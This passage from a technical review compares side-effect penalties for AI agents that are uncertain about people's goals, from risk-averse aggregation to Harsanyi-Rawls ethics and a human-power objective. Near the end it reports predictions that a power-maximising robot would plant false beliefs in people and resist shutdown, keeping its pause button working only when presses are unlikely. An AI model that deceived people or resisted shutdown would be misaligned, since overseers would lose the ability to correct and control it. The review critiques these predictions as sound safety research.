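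This penalty changes smoothly with β, so it has no jump like the one between 10% and 9%. It also responds to every loss, including those that would fall outside a tail. For losses between 0 and 1, it multiplies a goal's probability by at most e^β. At β = 2.3, this limit is about 10, the same as for the worst-10% average.

If losses have no upper limit, one extreme loss can dominate the result, and the expectation may be infinite if extreme losses are common enough. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the tail average for these heavy-tailed cases. They also show that estimates from a small sample are biased towards too little caution. In their setting, this makes the estimated reward too high on average. When the estimate is of losses, the same bias makes the penalty too low, partly because a small sample often contains no rare, severe losses.

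### Approximations that can reward harm

If the losses follow a bell curve, the exponential penalty simplifies to

average loss + (β/2) × variance of the loss.

Language-model developers already use a rule of this form when they train several reward models and subtract a multiple of the variance from the average score. Hahami and colleagues recommend it as the default for small collections of reward models, because the finer details of the distribution are too hard to estimate. Even the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71% with five reward models.

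Losses to possible goals rarely follow a bell curve, since most are near zero and a few are large. At β = 1, the approximation gives binning 0.173, close to the exact 0.185, but for large β it can exceed the largest possible loss. Hahami and colleagues illustrate the same flaw with ten reward models, eight of which give a response a high score while two flag it as bad. With enough weight on the variance, the combined score falls below the lowest of the ten, which is lower than any weighted average of them could be.

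A worse problem for side effects is that an agent can lower the variance by harming people who would otherwise lose nothing. With β = 10, the approximate penalty for binning is 0.5605. If the robot also scuffs the bench, causing a loss of 0.02 for everyone who wants to use it, the average loss rises, but the variance falls enough to lower the penalty to 0.5574. Neither the exact exponential penalty nor the tail average can fall when a loss rises.

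Another smooth version of the maximum has the same defect. An appendix to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes a weighted average in which each value's weight grows exponentially with the value. For losses of 1 and 0, with a sharpness of 5, the average is 0.993. If the second loss rises to 0.1, the average falls to 0.990. A smooth approximation of the maximum is therefore not always a safe substitute for it.

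### Mixing the average and the tail

Brown and colleagues combine the average and the tail average in a method called BROIL. Their agent infers possible reward functions from human demonstrations, then maximises

m · (average return) + (1 − m) · (average return over the worst share α of reward functions).

The designer chooses m, the share of the plain average in the mixture. Using this mixture as a penalty removes the drowning effect, because reducing any loss lowers the average part and never raises the tail part. Boxing therefore always has a lower penalty than binning.

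In the workshop, weighting the average over all goals and the average over the worst 10% equally makes the robot box for λ between about 1.0 and 1.9. Using the worst 5% instead helps very little, because both plans have a worst-5% average of 1. The robot then boxes for some λ only if the average over all goals gets more than 95% of the weight.

A linear program can find the best policy quickly, because an agent's return under any reward function is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Brown and colleagues solved a gridworld with 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop.

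One of their tests concerns a factory that can replace a machine's parts at a high cost or leave it alone. Leaving it alone costs little on average but has a small chance of costing a lot, especially if the machine is old. They drew 2,000 possible reward functions and looked at the worst 1%. The agent never replaced anything when it optimised only the overall average, but when it optimised only the average over the worst 1%, it always replaced the parts of the oldest machines and sometimes those of middle-aged ones. Optimising a mixture of the two greatly improved the worst outcomes for a small loss of average return.

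In this test, caution made the agent act more, because neglect caused harm and so doing nothing was the risky choice. A side-effect penalty, by contrast, defines the harm from doing nothing as zero.

In a second test, the agent saw a person walk to an exit over white squares, which left it unsure how bad the red squares were. The policy that maximised average reward took a shortcut through red. An agent that considered the worst 5% of reward functions also cut through one red square, because white squares might lower the reward too and a longer route has more of them. It avoided red entirely only when Brown and colleagues measured its return relative to the demonstrator's. So the quantity the designer averages over the worst cases can matter as much as the share of cases included.

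They also compared BROIL with an older method that guards against the worst reward function, even one that contradicts the demonstrations. The older method also avoided red squares, but it copied the demonstrator's mix of squares so closely that it often moved at random and was slow to leave. BROIL had better average and tail performance.

### Tests with simulated robots

Linear programs aren't practical for robots that move continuously and have to learn how their environment works. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, therefore built a version that improves a policy gradually by trial and error. At each update, it estimates the policy's return under every possible reward function and finds which functions are in the worst share α. It then multiplies the influence of those functions by

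m + (1 − m)/α,

and that of all the others by m. With m = 0.8 and α = 0.05, a function in the tail gets 4.8 times its usual influence and the others get 0.8 times. The factor 1/α is the opponent's cap from earlier in this section.

In one test, a robot had to reach a target and could cross a grey area on the way. Crossing was worth +5 on average but had a 5% chance of being worth −500. Robots trained mostly on the average drove through the area, while those trained mostly on the worst cases went around it. In a similar test, a robot arm entered a risky area less often as the weight on the worst cases increased.

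These tests can't show whether a tail average is better than a worst case, because in all three the tail average was exactly the worst case over the list. In the grey-area test, Javed and colleagues used the worst 4%, which contained only the value of −500 because that value had a probability of 5%. In the arm test, the worst reward had a 10% chance and the tail was the worst 10%. In the third test, with a cart on a track, seven reward functions were equally likely and the tail was 5%. The plain average in the mixture softened the worst case in these tests.

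Training on the tail alone was sometimes unstable. In the grey-area test, a policy with m = 0.2 beat one with m = 0 on both the average and the tail, although the m = 0 policy was supposed to maximise the tail. Javed and colleagues think this happened because a reward function's influence jumps when it enters or leaves the tail. They also tried the exponential formula, which has no such jump, and got similar results. The main difference was that, at low m, the robot cut across the edge of the grey area with the exponential formula but stayed out entirely with the tail average.

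Three further tests used rewards inferred from human preferences. In the first, a robot had to collect rubbish from a white area and stay out of a grey border. It learned from only three comparisons between human demonstrations. Being on white correlated strongly with the person's preferences but wasn't the reason for them. The second test used the robot arm again, and the third used the video game *Boxing*. The table compares the mixture with a method that infers rewards the same way but maximises only their average.

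| Test | Measure | Average only | Average and tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubbish | Pieces collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Rubbish | Steps in the grey border | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Robot arm | Steps at the target | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Robot arm | Steps in the uncertain area | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| *Boxing* | Hits scored minus hits taken | 1.6 | 23.9 |

In these tests, caution also improved performance on the task. The average inferred reward gave white squares about the same value as rubbish, so a robot could do well by staying on white. But some of the possible reward functions gave white squares a negative value, so a robot that also had to do reasonably well under those functions collected rubbish instead.

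The robot arm case is the closest of the three to the specimen problem, because no demonstration entered the uncertain area. The area's value could have been anything from strongly negative to strongly positive. The average was positive, so the agent that maximised the average entered the area.

The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears in the table. Javed and colleagues report results at the best value of m for the rubbish and *Boxing* tests, and the last two tests used only three training runs. An appendix gives a different result for the mixture on the rubbish task, where it collected 9.2 pieces but spent 2.0 steps in the border, more steps than the average-only method in the table. Javed and colleagues also kept only 20 sampled reward functions, so the worst 5% for the rubbish robot was a single function and its tail average was again a worst case.

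### Soft versions of the worst case in low-impact gridworlds

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, come closer to the problem of side effects. They wanted to avoid a flaw in an earlier method for low-impact agents, which brings a safety objective up to a threshold before pursuing the task. Agents trained that way sometimes stopped taking useful actions when the risk of breaching the threshold was too high.

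Smith and colleagues replace the threshold with a curve. Each objective, including the task itself, has a value x that can be positive or negative. In their preferred version, called SFELLA, the agent maximises the sum of

- ln(x + 1) for each positive x
- 1 − exp(−x) for each x that is zero or negative.

Gains therefore count less and less as they grow, while losses count more and more. For a loss L, the second line is 1 − exp(L), so the total falls exponentially with each loss, as in the exponential penalty with β = 1. Unlike that penalty, this formula doesn't take the logarithm of the sum or assign probabilities to the objectives.

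Without probabilities, the workshop robot does nothing. If the task reward and the four goals count as five equal objectives, binning scores −2.85, boxing −1.29 and doing nothing 0. Removing the layout goal raises boxing to 0.43, the best of the three. Implausible goals therefore affect this rule too, though less than they affect the worst case, because a large enough task reward can outweigh them.

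A simpler curve in the same paper leaves the task reward unchanged and squares each safety violation. Averaging squared losses over the goal distribution gives 0.103 for binning and 0.083 for boxing, and the robot boxes for λ between about 5.1 and 10.8. That range is slightly wider, in proportion, than the one for the worst-10% average, and the designer doesn't have to choose a tail size. Squaring works here because it reduces the minor losses from 0.1 to 0.01 while leaving the total losses at 1. But it does little for rare goals, because a total loss counts no more than it does in the plain average.

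Smith and colleagues tested SFELLA against the threshold method on four gridworld tasks, some from earlier work on low-impact agents. SFELLA learned faster on three and reached the same final performance. It also handled changes in the scale of the objectives somewhat better. In a foraging task with a new resource that never ran out, it collected more of that resource than an agent with a purely exponential curve, and gave up very little of the old one.

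The results support replacing a hard threshold with a gradual one when an agent has a few known objectives. A designer worried about side effects may have to consider thousands of possible goals. Smith and colleagues soften the strict worst case partly because they expect it to become too inflexible with only dozens of objectives, but their experiments don't test that many.

### A case where caution lowered success

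Penalising uncertainty can also make an agent worse at its task. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robot arms to do household and workshop tasks from comparisons between pairs of movements. During training, the planner adds a bonus for movements whose results are uncertain, so that the robot explores. An extra experiment turned this bonus into a penalty after training, to test whether the robot would become usefully cautious.

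| Task | Success, normal evaluation | Success, uncertainty penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Press a coffee machine's button | 86.2% | 51.0% |
| Open a tap | 89.5% | 85.9% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 36.4% | 6.4% |
| Open a drawer | 77.7% | 30.8% |

Success fell on all four tasks, although the drop for the tap is well within the margin of error. With the penalty, the standard errors for the coffee machine and the drawer were also above 20 points, so the size of those drops is unclear. Nabail and colleagues speculate that their uncertainty estimates are useful for finding things to explore but a poor guide to risk.

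The uncertainty in this experiment is about the robot's own learned models of its reward, its surroundings and the long-term value of its actions, not about the goals of bystanders. Nobody measured whether the penalty prevented any damage. The planner also subtracted a multiple of the uncertainty at every step instead of averaging over the worst cases. The risk for side-effect penalties is that predictions can vary widely for reasons unrelated to harm. In the rubbish test, the reward functions differed over what the person wanted, and hedging against that uncertainty helped. The robot arms had no comparable reason to avoid uncertain movements, and penalising those movements mostly stopped the arms from finishing their tasks.

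## Does it matter whether the goals belong to one person or to many?

It matters because a loss to a possible goal hurts someone only if somebody turns out to have that goal. The formulas in the earlier sections don't distinguish goals that somebody has from goals that somebody only might have. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that their set of value functions could represent different people, everything a single person might want, or anything in between.

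### One uncertain user or a hundred known ones

Until now, the workshop has had one next user, whose goal the robot doesn't know. Suppose instead that 100 people share the workshop and the designer knows what each of them wants. Sixty want the bench, 30 want their paints, two want a one-off specimen and eight want the old layout. Binning everything then causes a total loss of 30 × 0.1 + 2 × 1 + 8 × 1 = 13, or 0.13 per person, which equals the expected loss for one user whose goal is unknown.

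With one user, there is a 90% chance that binning the specimen causes a minor nuisance at worst. If the user wants the bench, nobody misses the specimen. With 100 known users, ten are certain to lose everything they came for.

Counting gains as zero, as the definition of loss does, is also easier to justify when the goals belong to different people. A single user might accept a small risk to a specimen in return for a good chance of a clearer bench, but sixty bench users can't accept that risk on behalf of two specimen owners.

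A robot that clears the workshop for a new user every day falls somewhere between the two. In a thousand days, binning destroys about 20 specimens that people wanted, but nobody could have known in advance whose they would be, and every user ran the same 2% risk. Many people find this less objectionable. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, cite psychological research suggesting that people are especially troubled when a policy concentrates all the risk on one victim.

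### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

The best-known argument for adding up different people's utilities is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of uncertain prospects follows expected utility theory, which scores a prospect by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results.
- The moral ranking of prospects follows the same theory.
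- If a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and it is better if it is also better for someone. This premise is called *ex-ante Pareto*, because it compares prospects before anyone knows how they turn out.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with two people, Ann and Bob. Let W(a, b) be the moral value of an outcome that gives Ann utility a and Bob utility b, with W(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin tosses:

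| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared luck | Ann gets a, Bob gets b | Both get 0 |
| Opposite luck | Ann gets a, Bob gets 0 | Ann gets 0, Bob gets b |

Either toss gives Ann a 50% chance of a and Bob a 50% chance of b. Both tosses are equally good for each of them, so by ex-ante Pareto they are equally good morally. Expected utility theory then gives

½ · W(a, b) + ½ · 0 = ½ · W(a, 0) + ½ · W(0, b),

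and therefore W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b). When Bob is unaffected, the moral ranking has to follow Ann's, which makes W(a, 0) a fixed multiple of her utility. The same holds for Bob. If the designer also treats people alike, the two multiples are equal and moral value is the sum of the utilities.

The theorem adds up utilities, which already include people's attitudes to risk. Amartya Sen objected that a sum of these utilities need not be a sum of well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one with 10 and one with 0 have about 3.2, so the sum favours the equal outcome even though total well-being is the same. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no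 single precise scale before decision theory supplied one.

Greaves's defence doesn't help a designer who adds up losses in attainable value, because the scale of those losses, γ^N, depends on the number of steps to a goal and not on anyone's attitude to risk. If people would accept a larger expected loss to avoid the risk of a total one, the designer should apply a convex function to each loss before adding them. Averaging squared losses, as in the last section, does this and is compatible with Harsanyi's premises. Those premises rule out taking the maximum, a tail average or a rank-weighted average across people, because none of these is a sum in which each person's term depends only on their own loss.

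### Rawls's argument for the worst-off

The philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing who they would be in it. He held that they would choose by *maximin*, making the worst-off position as good as possible, because they would have no basis for assigning probabilities to the different positions and wouldn't risk a decent standard of living. Maximin concerns how badly off people end up, so it is closer to the worst-case future return in *Be Considerate* than to the worst-case loss.

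Harsanyi had earlier proposed a similar thought experiment but gave the chooser an equal chance of being anyone. In the workshop with 100 known users, that chooser calculates the same expected losses as the robot with one user whose goals are uncertain. Harsanyi thus treats differences between people as uncertainty about one person, which Rawls rejects.

Harsanyi (1975) replied in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?* that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Someone in New York offered a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago would have to refuse the excellent job, because the plane to Chicago might crash. In another example, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Maximin requires giving the drug to the patient with cancer.

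The job example, which concerns one person's risks, is convincing. The antibiotic example concerns two people, and some readers will think the worse-off patient has at least some claim. Rawls also had an answer to the antibiotic example, which was that the principle applies to a society's basic institutions and not to small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor treats patients.

### Which premises apply to the robot

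When the robot is uncertain about one user's goal, the lottery over goals is real rather than hypothetical. Ex-ante Pareto then requires only that a plan at least as good as another under every goal the user might have is at least as good overall. Rawls's reasons for maximin hardly apply, because the designer usually has some evidence about the probabilities and nobody bears a loss for someone else's benefit. Even a designer with no evidence doesn't have to use maximin. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists three other rules for choosing without probabilities, including equal probabilities and minimax regret.

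The dispute is harder to settle when the goals belong to different people. Ex-ante Pareto ranks the two coin tosses above as equally good, although one is certain to leave Ann and Bob with equal luck and the other is certain to favour one of them. Greaves notes that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a reason to reject this premise. Others reject the use of expected utility theory for moral rankings because they think it is fairer to toss a coin to decide who suffers an unavoidable harm than to pick the victim outright. The theory ranks these two options as equal if the harm is equally bad whoever suffers it.

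Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree because they hold different moral ideals, not because either made a technical error. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* finds the argument for maximin unconvincing but adds that summing is only one of many functions that morality might require. A designer with many known users therefore has to make a moral choice that more data about their goals won't settle, while a designer with one user whose goals are uncertain mostly needs better probabilities.

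### Protecting the worst-off person

The 2021 preprint of *Be Considerate* contains a formula that treats the two kinds of variation differently. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give each person i a separate list of possible value functions V_ij with probabilities P_ij. The agent's final bonus depends on

the smallest value, over all people i, of α_i · Σ_j P_ij · V_ij(end),

where α_i is the caring coefficient for person i. The formula averages over what each person might want and then considers only the person with the lowest result. The researchers say that a welfare function named after Rawls inspired it. The 2022 conference version describes the idea in words only.

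Applying the same two steps to losses, with equal coefficients, shows how much the description of the users matters.

| Users of the workshop | Penalty, bin | Penalty, box | Robot boxes for λ between |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, goal unknown | 0.13 | 0.112 | 5.6 and 8.0 |
| 100 users, each with the same unknown goal | 0.13 | 0.112 | 5.6 and 8.0 |
| 100 users with known goals | 1 | 1 | Never |

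If nobody knows which user wants what, everyone has the same expected loss, and the rule uses the average loss. Once the goals are known, each person has only one possible goal, so the rule uses the worst-case loss and the robot never boxes. Learning the users' goals therefore makes the robot less useful, even though the goals haven't changed.

The coefficients can also have the wrong effect when values are positive, because a larger α_i raises a person's product and makes it less likely to be the lowest. Suppose Ann has a value of 0.5 and a coefficient of 2, while Bob has a value of 0.6 and a coefficient of 1. The products are 1.0 and 0.6, so the agent helps Bob, although Ann is worse off and the designer meant to care more about her. The kitchen and doll tests avoid this problem because they give −1 for each step, and a larger coefficient gives a person more protection when values are negative.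 On a 0-to-1 scale, the designer would have to divide each value by its coefficient instead of multiplying.

### When adding up harm gives unacceptable answers

Beckers and colleagues count an outcome as harmful only if its utility is below a default, such as a patient's normal state of health. They measure harm as the shortfall from either that default or the utility another action would have achieved, whichever is lower, so their measure ignores gains, as loss does.

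This already prevents some bad trades. In one example, a hospital could save five patients by killing a healthy passer-by for their organs. Adding up utilities favours the killing. If the default is everyone's current state of health, killing the passer-by causes harm and leaving the patients untreated causes none.

But adding up expected harm still leads to conclusions that most people reject. Beckers and colleagues discuss the philosopher Alastair Norcross's comparison of one premature death with 5,000,000 moderate headaches. If a death is N times as harmful as a headache, more than N headaches are worse than the death, however large N is. Norcross claims that most people would consider the death worse than any number of headaches.

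One alternative is *probability weighting*, which multiplies each harm by a weight w(p) instead of its probability p. The weights reflect how people react to risk, but those reactions are inconsistent. Norcross also considers a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of 5,000,000 people. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people ignore this risk when it comes from driving to buy headache tablets and exaggerate it when it comes from a poisonous gas. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and deaths rose.

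In the workshop at λ = 1, the robot boxes only if the weight on the specimen's 2% probability exceeds the earlier threshold of 0.11. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), which defends a rival definition, objects that it is unclear how to choose the weights systematically. This objection is strong for side-effect penalties, because people tend to ignore small risks, and weights that reflected this habit would remove the protection that rare goals need.

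The other alternative directly addresses how harm is distributed. The designer lists groups that a policy must not harm disproportionately. If a group's average harm exceeds the population's average by more than β, the policy gets an extra penalty α. Suppose the only listed group is the two specimen owners and β is 0.5. Binning causes them an average harm of 1, compared with 0.13 for all 100 users, so it gets the penalty, and boxing doesn't. At λ = 1, the robot then boxes if α is above 0.082.

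If the eight people who want the old layout are also a listed group, both plans get the penalty and the robot throws everything away. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that when every policy harms some listed group, only the sum distinguishes the policies. They suggest that the list could include every set of up to five people, but that would have the same result in the workshop. So the list of groups needs as much care as the list of plausible goals.

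### Measuring one person's power

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) is the most developed proposal that uses one rule for a single person's possible goals and another across people. Its robot tries to increase people's power to achieve whatever goals they might have, without trying to learn what anyone wants.

For each person h and possible goal g, C_g is the chance that the person would achieve the goal if they pursued it, discounted for delay. It resembles attainable value, but it uses a model of how people behave, mistakes included, and not the best possible policy. The person's power, in bits, is

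I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ, with ζ above 1.

A person who can reliably choose between two goals has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power, and one who can choose among four has 2 bits. A person who can achieve only one goal has zero power.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, one of which requires power to rise when some chance of success moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. This is the opposite of protecting the worst-affected goal, as a comparison with ζ = 2 shows.

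| Chances of achieving two goals | Sum of chances | Lowest chance | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.00 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.29 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows have the same average, but the top row ranks first by the worst case and the bottom row ranks first by the power measure. Heitzig and Potham want people to be able to rely on their options. However, their measure gives the robot little reason to protect a goal that is already hard to achieve. Lowering the chance of achieving a goal from 1 to 0.9 reduces the sum of squares by 0.19, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the sum by only 0.03.

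The parameter ζ determines how far the measure departs from the average. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) explains that the measure favours many moderate chances when ζ is small and a few very good ones when ζ is large. For example, a single certain goal is worth 0 bits at any ζ. Four goals with a chance of 0.6 each are worth 1.26 bits at ζ = 1, 0.53 at ζ = 2 and −0.21 at ζ = 3, so the single certain goal is worth more once ζ exceeds about 2.7.

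Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 because of a symmetry. If a person fully controls which of k outcomes occurs, their power is log₂ k. If chance decides, with probability 1/k for each outcome, their power is (1 − ζ) · log₂ k, which equals −log₂ k when ζ = 2. This symmetry isn't a reason to think that people value reliability to precisely that degree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also allow ζ = 1, which the reliability axiom excludes, and use it in their simulations, so their results don't show which ζ is best.

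The measure counts goals equally instead of weighting them by probability. Suppose one person might have any of the four workshop goals and could achieve each at the start. With ζ = 2, binning leaves 0.86 bits and boxing leaves 1.39, an advantage of 0.53 bits for boxing. If the designer lists 97 different ways of using the bench as separate goals, that advantage shrinks to 0.01 bits. Heitzig and Potham recognise that the choice of goals can distort the measure, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot could game that choice. Heitzig and Potham mention, as one remedy, weighting the goals by probabilities that the robot updates as it learns, which would bring back the goal distribution.

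### Combining power across people

To combine the power of different people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I_h), with ξ above 0,

where the sum is over people and I_h is the power of person h. Each person adds a term that shrinks as their power grows, so the least powerful people add the most. Somebody with enormous power adds almost nothing, and giving them more barely changes P. As ξ increases, P comes to depend almost entirely on the person with the least power. Apart from using a sum instead of an average, this is the exponential penalty from the last section, applied to low power instead of loss.

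The formula limits how far gains to some people can offset a loss to another. Suppose four people have 1 bit each and ξ = 2. Each contributes 2^(−2) = 1/4, so the sum is 1 and P is 0. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, that person's power falls to 0 bits and their contribution rises to 2^0 = 1. The other three still contribute something positive, however powerful they become, so the sum stays above 1 and P stays below its original value of 0.

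Heitzig and Potham prove the general version as a corollary. Taking one person from 1 bit to 0 can't be made up by any gains to k others who start at 1 bit, as long as

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

In their earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) chose ξ = 1, which makes one person's last choice outweigh any benefit to one other person. With ξ = 33, it would outweigh any benefit to the roughly 8 billion other people alive.

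With ξ = 2, the protection ends as soon as there are four other people instead of three. The sum then starts at 5/4, so the robot can take away one person's last choice if it raises each of the others above 2 bits, which means giving them slightly more than four reliable options instead of two. Ordinary trade-offs are possible above the last bit. With ξ = 1, for example, taking one option from someone who has many is acceptable if another person with the same number gains two.

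### Four users of the workshop

In the workshop example, the corollary implies that the agent does nothing. Suppose four users each have one of the four goals from the original table and a second goal that clearing the room doesn't affect. Each user starts with 1 bit. The table uses ζ = ξ = 2 and leaves out any gain to the bench user.

| | Sum over the four users | Power across people, P |
|---|---|---|
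| Do nothing | 1.00 | 0 |
| Bin everything loose | 2.56 | −1.35 |
| Box everything | 1.86 | −0.90 |

Either kind of clearing lowers the user who wants the old layout from 1 bit to 0. Even if boxing gave the bench user unlimited power, the sum would fall only to 1.61, so the robot does nothing. Unlike the worst case, the formula still ranks boxing above binning, because the specimen owner's term stays in the sum.

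With 100 users in the original proportions, the gains can outweigh the losses. Boxing beats doing nothing if it raises the 60 bench users from 1 bit to more than about 1.53 bits, while binning would have to raise them to about 1.68. The eight people who want the old layout still lose their only choice. The robot may do this to them if enough other people benefit, which is hard to reconcile with an individual right.

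Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and cite the corollary as an example. They defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. That defence makes sense only when the goals belong to different people, since one person's possible goals have no rights against each other.

### Predicted behaviour and evidence

The robot's full objective also discourages swings in power over time and uncertainty about future power. Heitzig and Potham use small models to predict how such a robot would behave, and several of the predictions are appealing. The robot would usually divide resources equally, make commitments that people can plan around and follow social norms that help people achieve their goals.

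It would also limit how many options it offers, because people make more mistakes when they choose from a long menu. The best number is (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1), where b measures how reliably the person picks the best option. With b = 3, that gives about 19 options at ζ = 2 and about 10 at ζ = 3.

The robot would sometimes ask for confirmation before it obeys. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and discounts each step by a factor of 0.99. Obeying at once gives a discounted success rate of 0.89. Asking for confirmation once raises this to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay.

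Other predictions are more worrying. The robot might give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them coordinate. It would probably stop people from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help. In one numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves its pause button working only if it expects less than about a 9% chance that the person will press it at each opportunity. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase people's measured power. A designer who doesn't fully trust that measure has good reason to consider them undesirable.

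Heitzig and Potham mention that their measure could instead be used as a constraint. The robot would help its current user but avoid actions that reduce people's combined power in the long run. This is closer to a side-effect penalty than having the robot aim only to increase that power, but they haven't tested it.

The proposal rests on axioms and toy models. The 2025 paper includes one learning experiment, in a small gridworld where a locked door separates a person from the square they want to reach. The robot doesn't know which square that is and treats every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The gridworld had only one person in it, so the experiment didn't test the rule for combining power across people.
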